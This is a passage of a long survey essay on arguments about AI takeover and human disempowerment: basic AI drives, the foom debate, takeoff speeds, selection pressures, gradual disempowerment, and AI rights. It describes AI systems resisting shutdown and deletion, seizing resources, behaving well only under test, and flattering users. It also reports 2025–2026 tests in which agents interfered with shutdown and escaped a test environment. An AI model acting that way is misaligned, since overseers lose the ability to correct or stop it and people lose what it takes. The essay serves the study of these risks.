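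*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in Memphis in March 2008, uses the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot counts as intelligent in his sense if it chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A faster algorithm would improve every future game, so the robot has a strong reason to rewrite its software and to get round any barriers its designers have put in place. But a careless rewrite could leave it preferring draughts, which would be a disaster by its present standards. It therefore has reason to study how it works, state its goal precisely, and protect that goal from change.

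The robot should also make its preferences consistent. Omohundro imagined someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. That person could drive between the three cities forever without ending up anywhere better. Rivals can exploit such inconsistencies, so a machine that can inspect itself would try to remove them first. According to a theorem in economics, an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a numerical score.

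The last two steps concern the outside world. A chess-playing robot can't play chess once someone switches it off, so it will try to prevent that. It will also try to get more space, time, matter and energy, because these help with almost any goal, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom this hurts.

Omohundro allowed a few exceptions to the rule that machines protect their goals. In one, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, a machine in conflict with others might change its own goals by adding a desire for revenge, and let its rivals see this so that they would believe its threats.

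### From useful resources to taking ours

Omohundro's argument needs several more premises before it implies that a machine would take what people need, because having a use for something doesn't always lead to taking it. Almost every shopkeeper could use more floor space, for example, but few try to seize the shop next door.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model that makes most of them explicit. They divide the universe into regions, and people live in one of them. Let u be the best result the machine can achieve in the other regions without any resources from the human one, and v the result it could achieve with them. Let d be the most that the condition of the human region could matter to the machine. If taking the resources pays back whatever it uses up, as a solar panel repays the energy that went into making it, then the machine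 will certainly take some whenever

v − u > d.

For a machine that doesn't care about the human region at all, d is zero and any gain is enough.

This still leaves several conditions to establish. The machine must have a goal that more resources would help with, and must pursue it as far as it can. A machine that wanted only a thousand paperclips might stop when it had them, although Bostrom has pointed out that it could keep gathering resources to make sure it had counted correctly. The machine must also be able to take the resources despite people's resistance, and get more by taking than by trading. Finally, it must be patient, because only the final state of the universe matters in the model, and a machine that cared mainly about this week might not try to take the resources.

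Even when all this is true, the theorem shows only that the machine would take something from the region. It might put solar panels on a desert that nobody uses. To argue that it would take everything, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy universe made of ones and zeros, in which the machine's goal is to have as many ones as possible. It can burn a digit for energy, and use energy to turn a zero into a one. If the digits in the human region don't count toward its goal, it burns all of them, or all but one, provided there were enough zeros elsewhere to turn into ones. If they do count, it still burns them or turns them into ones, and people may have wanted some other pattern. The example assumes that the machine has already won, because nobody in this universe can fight back or offer a trade.

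The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that having plenty elsewhere is no reason to leave anything behind. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about 100 million, or ten days' worth of sunlight. A machine would therefore have much more use for the land than for the creatures on it, as in Moravec's example of the field, but here it would take the land without paying rent.

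Tipler's point is stronger if the machine cares about people even slightly. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a machine that already used the rest would gain very little by taking Earth's share, and a small concern for people could outweigh the gain. A machine still confined to Earth would have only that share, so on this reasoning people would be in most danger early on.

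### Does a machine have to want power?

Many critics think these arguments read human ambition into machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 2015 that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, which is different from wanting to take over the world. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, observes that today's systems feel no pain, joy, fear or love, and have no sense of their place in the world.

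Omohundro's robot doesn't need to feel anything, however. A chess program takes the queen if that helps it win, with no wish to humiliate its opponent. Bostrom agrees with Pinker that goals and intelligence are separate. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Pinker concludes that a clever machine need not want to rule, but for Bostrom it also need not want anything good, and it might take control as a means to some other goal.

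Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can predict how their actions will affect the wider world and themselves. An ordinary chess program chooses only among moves on a board, so it has no way to stop someone from unplugging it. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) rejected the idea that AI of the kind already in use would threaten whatever stood between it and its goal.

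Two earlier critics, Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, argued that cooperation and trade also help with almost any goal, so an intelligent machine should behave well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree as long as the machine gains more by trade than by force, which they think is a reasonable assumption unless the machine is much more powerful than all of humanity. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges an earlier step in the argument, the inference that machines will seek power because it is useful for many goals.

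Tests of models in 2025 and 2026 give Omohundro some support. In artificial situations, some models interfered with attempts to shut them down or worked around restrictions that blocked their tasks. In one incident in 2026, hundreds of agents whose tasks were accidentally impossible broke out of their test environment, and some worked on getting better internet access because it might be useful later. Nobody had told them to do this. But these agents were trying to finish particular tasks, which is very different from following a lasting plan to accumulate resources.

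### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

A machine that wanted people's resources would still have to be strong enough to take them. In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated whether one AI project would pull far ahead of everyone else or many would advance together. Both expected machines to surpass people eventually. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collected the exchange, and "foom" became the usual nickname for an AI that rapidly improves itself until it can dominate the world.

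Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are so good at improving one another that it plans to keep them secret until it can take over most industries. He argued that few investors would believe this plan, and that a similar claim about a small AI project deserves the same doubt. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive. Hanson thought it fell short because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

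Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had improved only a small part of the work. If a tool gets 50 per cent better but accounts for 5 per cent of what its makers achieve, they gain only 2.5 per cent, which may be too little to lead to the next improvement. If it accounts for half, they gain 25 per cent. Engelbart could help people cut and paste, but he couldn't improve the brains that wrote the sentences. An AI that redesigned its own mind would be improving the part that contributes most to what it achieves.

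Kaj Sotala, who wrote a summary for the book, compares this to interest on a bond. If an investor spends the interest each year, the total received grows linearly, but if the investor reinvests it, the growth is exponential. Yudkowsky didn't think such an equation could predict how fast an AI would improve. He also knew that self-improvement can stall, as it did with Eurisko, an early program that modified its own rules of thumb but soon ran out of useful changes. He claimed that an AI would either stall like this or improve very rapidly, because only a narrow range of speeds would look gradual to people.

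Hanson replied that economies are already full of loops in which one improvement speeds up another, and that these usually add up to steady growth because other things get harder. He estimated that an AI would have to become more capable by over twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportance to world domination within a week. Yudkowsky said he had in mind some years of ordinary development before a much faster stage, and that even a two-year foom would be enough for his argument. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its AI secret.

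Hanson and Yudkowsky also read history differently. Hanson argued that the pioneers of each great transition had gained less than the pioneers of the one before. A few thousand early humans are the ancestors of everyone alive, but when farming spread, the invading farmers contributed only about 20 to 50 per cent of later populations in the places he cited, because local people copied them. Western Europe started the Industrial Revolution, yet its share of world population fell from about 18 per cent in 1500 to 4 per cent. He added that ideas now spread faster and economies depend more on one another. Yudkowsky objected that everyone in this history had similar brains. He argued that a billion squirrels can't compete with one person, and thought a large unified mind might have a similar advantage over billions of people who can only talk to each other.

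Later events have not settled the matter. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a discussion of whose predictions did better, argued that computing power had mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected. This favors Hanson, since a project that has to buy its chips from others will find it hard to outpace them. But Hanson had been sympathetic to Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common knowledge by hand, whereas today's models learn mostly from vast amounts of text. Yudkowsky has since said that such systems became general faster and earlier than even he had argued.

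Hanson (2017) argued in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep firms and nations under control, even though these are already cleverer and more powerful than individuals. He expected the same methods to work on AI, unless one small team's system became better at innovating or stealing than the rest of the world put together, including all other AIs. But these methods work on firms partly because employees can refuse an order or talk to the police. A firm made up entirely of copies of one machine might have no member willing to do either.

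### How fast the leader pulls away

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that whether one project comes to dominate depends mainly on how fast machines improve. A project has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to dominate the world completely. *Takeoff* is the period in which machines go from roughly human intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom called it slow if it took decades or longer, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes, hours or days.

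He compares the length of a takeoff with the leading project's head start over the next one. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. If AI projects are also months or a few years apart, the leader would complete a fast takeoff before the second project began its own. If takeoff is slow, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

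Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both projects grow at the same rate. If their capabilities double every two years, the leader is only about 19 per cent more capable. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable, and if they double every week, about 67 million times. This assumes that growth continues and the runner-up can't steal the leader's methods.

Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), questions both assumptions. A leader's progress may slow at some point, which gives the others time to catch up. Wu also argues that it takes less power to resist domination than to achieve it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, yet it did not gain control of the world.

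The American example is ambiguous, though, because the United States also had reasons not to try. Bostrom thought a machine might have fewer. Human leaders may be satisfied with what they have, doubt their own judgment, or fear that their subordinates will disobey. A machine that maximises a single goal wouldn't necessarily have such doubts, and its parts could all share that goal, so they might not disobey or leak its plans.

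A drawback of a slow takeoff is that hardly anyone could control events, though many people could influence them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that people would have time to test weaker systems and involve governments, but that ordinary political and economic competition would largely determine the result.

### When no machine dominates

Bostrom used the term *multipolar outcome* for a world in which many powerful machines or groups compete and none dominates. Like Hanson, he expected copying to make wages collapse and to enrich the owners of capital.

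He was less confident that they would stay rich. If some families chose to have many children, or made millions of digital descendants, even an enormous fortune would eventually provide only a bare living for each heir. Machine workers might fare worse, because an employer could start a fresh copy of a rested, enthusiastic worker every morning and delete it at night, when it had become tired and less productive. Such a worker might suffer little, but might also have chosen little about its life.

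A multipolar world might not last either. Bostrom thought a later breakthrough could give one group a decisive advantage, or the competitors might agree on a treaty enforced by machines. Either outcome would create a singleton. The treaty could protect people if they still had enough power to influence its terms.

### Would several rivals be safer?

If one machine dominates, people's fate depends on its goals. A benevolent machine could end the competition for land and energy and guarantee everybody a living, while an indifferent one could take whatever people had, with no rival to stop it. If there are many machines, their goals still matter, but a benevolent machine that grows too slowly may lose ground to a less scrupulous one. People's prospects then also depend on how the machines compete, such as whether they respect property and whether any of them gains from having people around.

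Wu argues that people would be safer with several competing AIs than with one dominant AI. If one AI tried to exterminate humanity, a rival might stop it because the rival expected to gain less from human extinction than the first AI would. People might also regain some power while the AIs held one another in check.

But Wu assumes the balance of power by defining the competitive world as one in which no AI can destroy or control another. That balance also protects people only against a plan that favours one machine over its rivals. If all the machines gain by building on farmland, none has a reason to object. In the two-population model, a hundred machines crowd people equally whether the machines belong to one group or ten. People might also die in a war between machines, even if none of the machines was hostile to people.

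Whether several competing AIs are safer than one dominant AI depends largely on whether it is easier to protect people or to kill them. Imagine five AIs, each with an even chance of being hostile. If one friendly AI is enough to protect people, they die only if all five are hostile, which has a probability of about 3 per cent. If one hostile AI is enough to kill them, the probability that they die is about 97 per cent. With a single dominant AI, it would be 50 per cent. The figures for five AIs assume that each turns out friendly or hostile independently of the others. If their makers all used the same flawed training method, the five might fail together, and the risk would be 50 per cent again.

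### Extinction by default

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had worked on the 2016 model, took the darkest view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that developers grow an AI through training rather than design it, so they can't choose exactly what it will want. Training rewards good behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour while the machine is weak. People evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, then invented sweeteners that supply none. A superintelligence might likewise end up with strange goals that have little to do with human welfare, and would then use the matter and energy people need to live.

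Their institute, MIRI, takes the same position in *The Problem* (2024), which states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It argues that machines will not stop at the human level, will very likely pursue goals, and will very likely pursue the wrong ones. As evidence for the first point, it notes that AI went from never beating the weakest professionals at the board game Go to never losing to the strongest in about a year. It calls for an aggressive government response, and Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence.

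In their view, having several superintelligences would not help. Yudkowsky has argued that such machines could understand one another well enough to make reliable bargains, and that they would exclude people, who would have nothing to offer and no way to check the terms. This answers Wu only if the machines can trust each other. Otherwise, some might still find it useful to keep people alive.

The case for extinction also requires more than a wrong goal, because a machine with such a goal might still care about people a little, and it could leave Earth its sunlight by giving up a tiny part of the energy it could use. Yudkowsky answered this in 2024 by comparing Earth's share of the Sun's output to $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion, and said that asking a billionaire for $77 doesn't usually work. He is right that being able to spare something is no reason to give it away. But some billionaires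 do give money to strangers, and nobody yet knows how to tell in advance whether a machine would spare the sunlight.

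## 2023 to 2025: selection among AI systems and the gradual loss of human influence

Yudkowsky and Soares fear that training will give a machine the wrong goals. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had already argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that how one developer designs a machine matters less than which machines others keep and copy. He predicted that competition would favour systems that look after themselves, even if some developers built kind ones. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), described a danger that could arise without selfish machines. They argued that markets, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on them, and that AI could end that dependence.

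### Three conditions for selection

Natural selection does not require genes. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that produce it in any population:

1. *Variation*: individuals differ from one another.
2. *Retention*: later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. *Differences in fitness*: some variants spread faster than others.

Web browsers are one of Hendrycks's examples of selection. They differed in speed and features, each release kept much of the previous one, and users abandoned browsers that worked badly. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

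He thinks AI meets the conditions just as easily. Armies, companies and private users want different things from AI and adapt it to their own work, which produces variation. Developers copy a successful model or build the next version on top of it. Even when they train a new one from scratch, they reuse methods and data that worked before, so it resembles earlier models. Systems that are cheaper or more accurate attract more users, and rival companies imitate them.

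This shows that selection will happen, but not how strong it will be or what it will favour. Hendrycks expects selection to be strong if AI systems are numerous and varied, change quickly, and face intense commercial or military competition.

### Why selfish systems would spread

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. These killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths and require no malice. An AI that puts people out of work is selfish by the same definition, even if it has no concept of a person.

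He expects such traits to spread because they give a system more options. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its own only to avoid getting caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and it can sometimes profit from breaking the law too. If it earns more, other companies will copy it.

A system can also spread by being hard to remove. A program that only writes advertisements is easier for a company to cancel than one that also runs its payroll and orders its stock. Or a system might spread because it merely seems useful, since developers train models partly on human approval, which can reward answers that people like over true ones.

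Something like this happened in 2025. In April OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In August it replaced the model GPT-4o, but brought it back for paying customers because so many users objected. Users' support can therefore keep a model in use without any planning by the model. The April case also shows that a developer can reverse a bad trait within days once people notice it.

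Hendrycks's bleakest prediction is that, among systems that can edit their own values, those that cared about anything besides spreading would lose ground to those that didn't, much as music lovers do in Bostrom's 2004 argument.

### Why kindness might not evolve

Selection does not always produce predators, since animals and people often help one another. Hendrycks reviews the usual explanations for this cooperation and finds that most would lead machines to help each other rather than people.

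Two of the mechanisms behind cooperation rely on repayment. An animal may help another that will return the favour, or help openly and gain a good reputation. Either mechanism could work while people have something to offer machines, as Butler hoped in 1863. Once machines can do everything better, Hendrycks expects them to have as little reason to cooperate with people as people have to cooperate with ravens.

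Another explanation is kinship. According to a rule of the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative if

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely related they are. For full siblings, r is one half. Two identical copies of a program would have an r of 1, so selection would favour any help that did more good than it cost. Between a program and a person r is zero, and no benefit is large enough.

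Groups whose members cooperate can also defeat groups whose members don't. That would protect people only if teams of people and machines did better than teams of machines alone. Hendrycks agrees that a varied group often judges better than an individual, but points out that adding toddlers to a jury would not improve its judgment.

Very intelligent machines might also work out that harming people is wrong. For that to keep people safe, there must be moral truths that reason can discover, those truths must be good for people, and the machines must act on them. If each of these conditions independently had an 80 per cent chance of being met, the chance of all three being met would be only about 51 per cent.

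### What Hendrycks would do about it

Hendrycks considers every remedy imperfect, so he wants to use several at once. Developers would reward good behaviour in training, add a separate "conscience" that blocks harmful actions, and inspect what happens inside the model. Training rewards alone would not be enough, because a system might behave well only while it was being tested. Volkswagen's cars did this, using software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests.

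He also proposes a "Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems that restrains any member that tries to dominate. Like Moravec's law-abiding companies, it would fail against a member stronger than the rest combined, and it would be disastrous if the members conspired against people. To prevent a conspiracy, people might design the machines so that they could not spread without human help. But a machine that could spread without that help would spread faster, so Hendrycks expects selection to gradually remove this safeguard.

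He also proposes that governments regulate AI as strictly as aviation, withhold rights from AI systems for several decades, and cooperate to reduce the competition that drives the process. If competition is the cause, the last proposal matters most, but it faces the same problem of trust between governments as Joy's relinquishment.

### Could people breed tame machines?

Dogs also evolved by selection, but most of them are not selfish in the way lions are. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make this their central criticism in *The Selfish Machine?*. Breeders decided which dogs would have puppies, and often killed those that attacked people. Dogs met Lewontin's conditions throughout, yet selection made them meek and obedient.

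They accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He uses a broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that AI will undergo natural selection, but then predicts the results of blind selection, in which nobody chooses. AI development also differs from ordinary evolution in that engineers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competing systems. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that a deceptive chatbot gains nothing from deceiving anyone, since its future copies don't depend on the deception.

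In an appendix, Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding. His reply, which resembles Vinge's objection to safety rules, is that a company that picks the safer system may lose to a rival that doesn't, so competition determines which systems are used even though people formally choose them. He adds that selection against a trait works poorly if the system can hide the trait, and comes too late once people depend on the system.

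The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), complained that Hendrycks had offered a string of verbal arguments where he needed a model. A formal model of when selection favours helpful machines followed in 2026, but an equation that Hendrycks himself cites is enough to locate the disagreement. The geneticist George Price showed that

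change in the average trait = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / W.

Here z is how strongly an individual has the trait, w is how many copies it leaves, and W is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. E(w × Δz) measures how much the copies differ from their originals, averaged over the population. Customers and regulators affect the first term when they reject harmful systems, and developers affect the second when they retrain the next version.

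Suppose AI systems that bend the rules leave 10 per cent more copies in each generation than those that don't. If they start as 1 per cent of all systems, they reach half after about 48 generations. Now suppose developers catch a fraction c of the rule-bending copies in each generation and retrain them to obey. Each rule-bender then leaves 1.1 × (1 − c) rule-bending copies for every copy that a rule-following system leaves. The trait can spread from low numbers only if that figure is above 1, which requires c to be below about 9 per cent. If developers catch 10 per cent, the trait disappears. If they catch 5 per cent, it levels off at 45 per cent of the population.

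So breeders can withstand a modest commercial advantage for rule-benders, but only if they can detect them. Rule-benders that hide well have a lower c than clumsy ones, so imperfect inspection favours them. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument is circular, because a machine with selfish intentions to hide must already be selfish. They also see no compelling reason to expect developers to miss a trait that builds up over many generations. The circularity objection holds for scheming machines but not for flattery, which can spread because people approve of it, without any intention to deceive.

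Boudry and Friederich accept that there is a danger if AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human control. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the biologist Eörs Szathmáry and two co-authors make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. A model that anyone can download falls somewhere between the two, because people still make the copies but no single breeder decides which ones survive.

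Even successful breeding produces only the traits that the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich point out that some owners breed dogs to be vicious, and that an army could "domesticate" an AI to kill efficiently. AI's breeders are mostly companies and governments, so whether tame machines serve everyone else depends on whether those institutions do.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people influence institutions. People do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence without anyone intending it, because institutions that need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers must keep enough people alive, capable and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because people have never lived without it.

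In the US economy, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, and wages and other payments for labour about 60 per cent. A café serves coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If machines do that work instead, the café may earn more by supplying machines or their owners.

Companies would have reasons to switch to machine workers besides the ease of copying them. Payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules apply to human workers but not to software. Expecting automation can also speed it up. Students who think machines will read X-rays in ten years may not train as radiologists, and the resulting shortage would give hospitals another reason to buy the machines.

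People might end up richer than before but with little say in what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people cannot meet their basic needs, perhaps because machines outbid them for land and energy, as in Moravec's scenario. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presented absolute disempowerment as a flowchart for risk managers, running from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford necessities. The flowchart makes these steps easier to check but does not show how likely they are. The paper concluded that much of the protection would have to come after the technology is developed, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

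Culture depends on people in a different way, because a recipe, a song or a political creed spreads only if people pay attention to it and pass it on. Many harmful ideas have spread anyway, but an idea that destroyed everyone who believed it would disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas, so an idea could eventually spread without benefiting or even interesting any human community.

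Kulveit and colleagues offer "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023, as an early hint. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread mostly because people found it fascinating and shared it, so it is weak evidence for a culture that doesn't need people. It does show that a pattern can pass from one model to another without any developer intending it.

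The state needs people to pay for it, defend it and carry out its orders. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, especially if their relatives are in the crowd. Officials can delay an unjust order or leak it. Automated police and administrators might not refuse, delay or leak orders, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began. Elections might continue, but laws could become so complicated that voters and even ministers would need AI to explain them.

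### A state that lives on AI companies

A hypothetical country raises £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending, and the rest from companies. If a tenth of the workforce went on strike for a year, the government would lose about £8 billion, or 8 per cent of its revenue. Twenty years later, machines do most of the work and revenue has doubled to £200 billion, but only £10 billion comes from people. The same strike would now cost the government £1 billion, or half of 1 per cent of its revenue. The finance minister would worry much more about a few AI companies threatening to leave than about the strike.

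The financial reason for funding schools weakens as well. Suppose £1 billion spent on schools used to add £3 billion to future wages. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, the state got back £1.2 billion. If the same schools now add only £500 million to wages, it gets back £200 million and would do better to build power lines for data centres. A government that cares about children will still pay for schools, and can easily afford to with twice the revenue, but it no longer loses money by neglecting them.

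Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which live mainly on outside income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens. Several Gulf monarchies provide their citizens with generous services and charge them no income tax, but give them little political power. Oil money also helps rulers keep the loyalty of the army and leading families. Kuwait's elected parliament was unusually strong for the region until the emir suspended it in 2024.

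Norway is a counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969, saved much of the income in a public fund, and remained a democracy. Botswana has held elections since independence in 1966 while relying largely on diamonds, and its ruling party gave up power after losing in 2024. Both countries had elected governments before the oil and diamond income began. Most Gulf monarchies did not, so oil may have preserved their system rather than created it. Political scientists still disagree about how much oil itself helps keep autocrats in power.

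These cases suggest that, before income from AI becomes large, a country should settle who controls it and how citizens can remove those who misuse it. They don't show that this would be enough. Norwegians still do most of their country's work and pay high taxes, and oil never replaced their teachers, judges or soldiers. Even the most autocratic oil state needs people to guard its rulers. AI could remove a state's need for its people's work, taxes and protection at about the same time.

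### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to correct another, as people usually do, shifts the problem to the second institution. Moravec proposed, for example, that if companies stop paying wages, the state can tax them and support everyone. But people who live on state payments depend more on the government, just when the government depends less on them. Similarly, if people try to protect culture by letting the state decide what AI may publish, they give it more power over what voters believe.

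Influence also passes easily from one institution to another. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. AI companies with far larger profits could lobby for lower taxes and promote the view that resisting automation is backward. If the public agreed, politicians would have less reason to tax the companies, whose profits would then grow further.

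People can lose power through this process even if nobody wants them to and the machines do exactly what they are told. A manager automates an office because a competitor has done so. A defence minister buys autonomous weapons because a neighbouring country has them. A lonely person talks to an AI that never gets tired of listening. Each choice may be reasonable, and anyone who refuses bears the disadvantage alone while changing almost nothing.

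### Would owners and voters lose control?

The most detailed criticism comes from a reader who admired much of the paper. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that reader's set of rough notes, argues that if machines do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If machines did earn wages, copying would probably push those wages down to subsistence, as in Hanson's model, and governments could tax whatever was left. The notes conclude that a few people would hold most of the power, rather than humanity losing it altogether. They rate everyone losing power despite aligned AI as about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI.

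The two outcomes may feel much the same to a person with no shares and no political connections, but the difference matters more for deciding what to do. Wider ownership and stronger checks on those in control might solve most of the problem if a small group keeps control. If even the owners lose control, those measures come too late or reach the wrong people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that ownership is fragile. It cites the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property also depends on a state that enforces it. A worker whose savings are confiscated can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments may have nothing left if they are taken.

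People can also own something without controlling it. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors said they had little idea what their own shares were doing, and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their companies. A sceptic replied that companies still serve their shareholders quite well. That is a good reason to expect dividends to continue, but weaker evidence that shareholders would decide the direction of a largely automated economy.

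The same sceptic asked why voters would put up with it. If people were starving while machines built golden statues, some politician could surely win by promising to stop this. The paper's answer is that AI would by then shape what voters hear and want, and that elections might no longer change much. This is possible, but the paper never describes how one country would get from a normal election to that point, and the sceptic was right to ask for such an account.

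*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sketches a scenario in which about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Customers prefer the systems that flatter them. People gradually come to believe that machines deserve to spend resources on their own projects, partly because this belief justifies what people are already doing. The few who object use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks. The writer found this scenario more convincing than expected. But it requires machines to stay slightly misaligned for years, and the writer suggests that AIs doing research at superhuman speed would either fix the flaw or turn out to be dangerous themselves.

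### Could an honest assistant protect people?

If everyone had a truthful AI adviser, people could ask whether they were about to lose control and what to do about it. Many critics consider this the best answer to the whole argument. Only a small number of leaders would need to cooperate, too, since few countries and companies build the most advanced systems.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough, and a commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* identifies this as a central disagreement between them and their critics. Even if people had aligned assistants, institutions would have assistants too. A tax office's AI would presumably work for the tax office, and a citizen's assistant might understand the rules perfectly but be unable to change them. Competition would also remain even if the advice were honest. An adviser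 could truthfully tell a company that everyone would benefit from slowing down, but that it would go bankrupt if it slowed down alone.

People may also ignore good advice. A commenter in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* noted that an assistant that follows its user's wishes will also respect a wish not to have cherished beliefs questioned. Another replied that if only 1 per cent of people listened, human influence over the future might fall a hundredfold but would not vanish, because that 1 per cent could still compete. If so, humanity might survive, but the other 99 per cent could still lose their influence.

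Estimates of the danger differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually hand the Earth to AI in a way that led to human extinction. Neither this figure nor the much lower one in the critic's notes was calculated from a model.

### Acting before it is obvious

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure how much of the economy and how many important decisions AI controls. They also suggest requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue, limiting what AI systems may own, and giving people AI delegates that represent their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have a strong reason to evade costly rules and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay that strongly supports their diagnosis, found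 no good solution among the proposals so far.

According to the critic's notes, however, the slow pace would give people time to understand the problem, and by then they would have powerful AI to help. This works if they notice the problem while their votes, money and labour still give them influence. In the example of the changing state, a strike could at first cost the treasury 8 per cent of its revenue, but it loses nearly all its force over twenty years. Public services may well improve over the same period, so people might see little reason to complain until complaints no longer had any effect.

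*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. The assumption is questionable, because building better AI requires enormous investment, reliable electricity and relative political peace. Mass unemployment could bring riots, a financial crisis or a government elected to shut down data centres. Any of these might let people take back some control, although a government that already had automated police might use the same crisis to tighten its own control.

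## 2024 to 2026: rights, trade and the choice between taking and sharing

Kulveit and colleagues described how people might lose their influence without anyone attacking them. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein were more worried about a war. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), which first circulated in 2024, they argue that under present law people and misaligned machines would each do best by striking first. They think both sides would gain more from peace if machines could own property, make contracts and sue in court.

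The argument concerns machines of "moderate power", which people cannot reliably control but which could still lose a war against them or suffer badly in winning it. People can switch off weaker machines and could not threaten far stronger ones.

### Why each side would strike first

The law treats an AI system as its developer's property. If a system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the developer has good reason to delete or retrain the first system. The system can't pursue its own goals in its spare time or pay for its own upkeep, because the developer owns all its time and everything it earns.

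A machine that can plan ahead will expect the company running it to delete it, and may resist. The police, and perhaps the army, would then side with the company, so the machine would have to disable everyone who might help the company. The company benefits from a shutdown, but everybody shares the risk of retaliation.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. The first number in each cell is the payoff to people and the second is the payoff to machines.

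| | Machines attack | Machines leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **People leave machines alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

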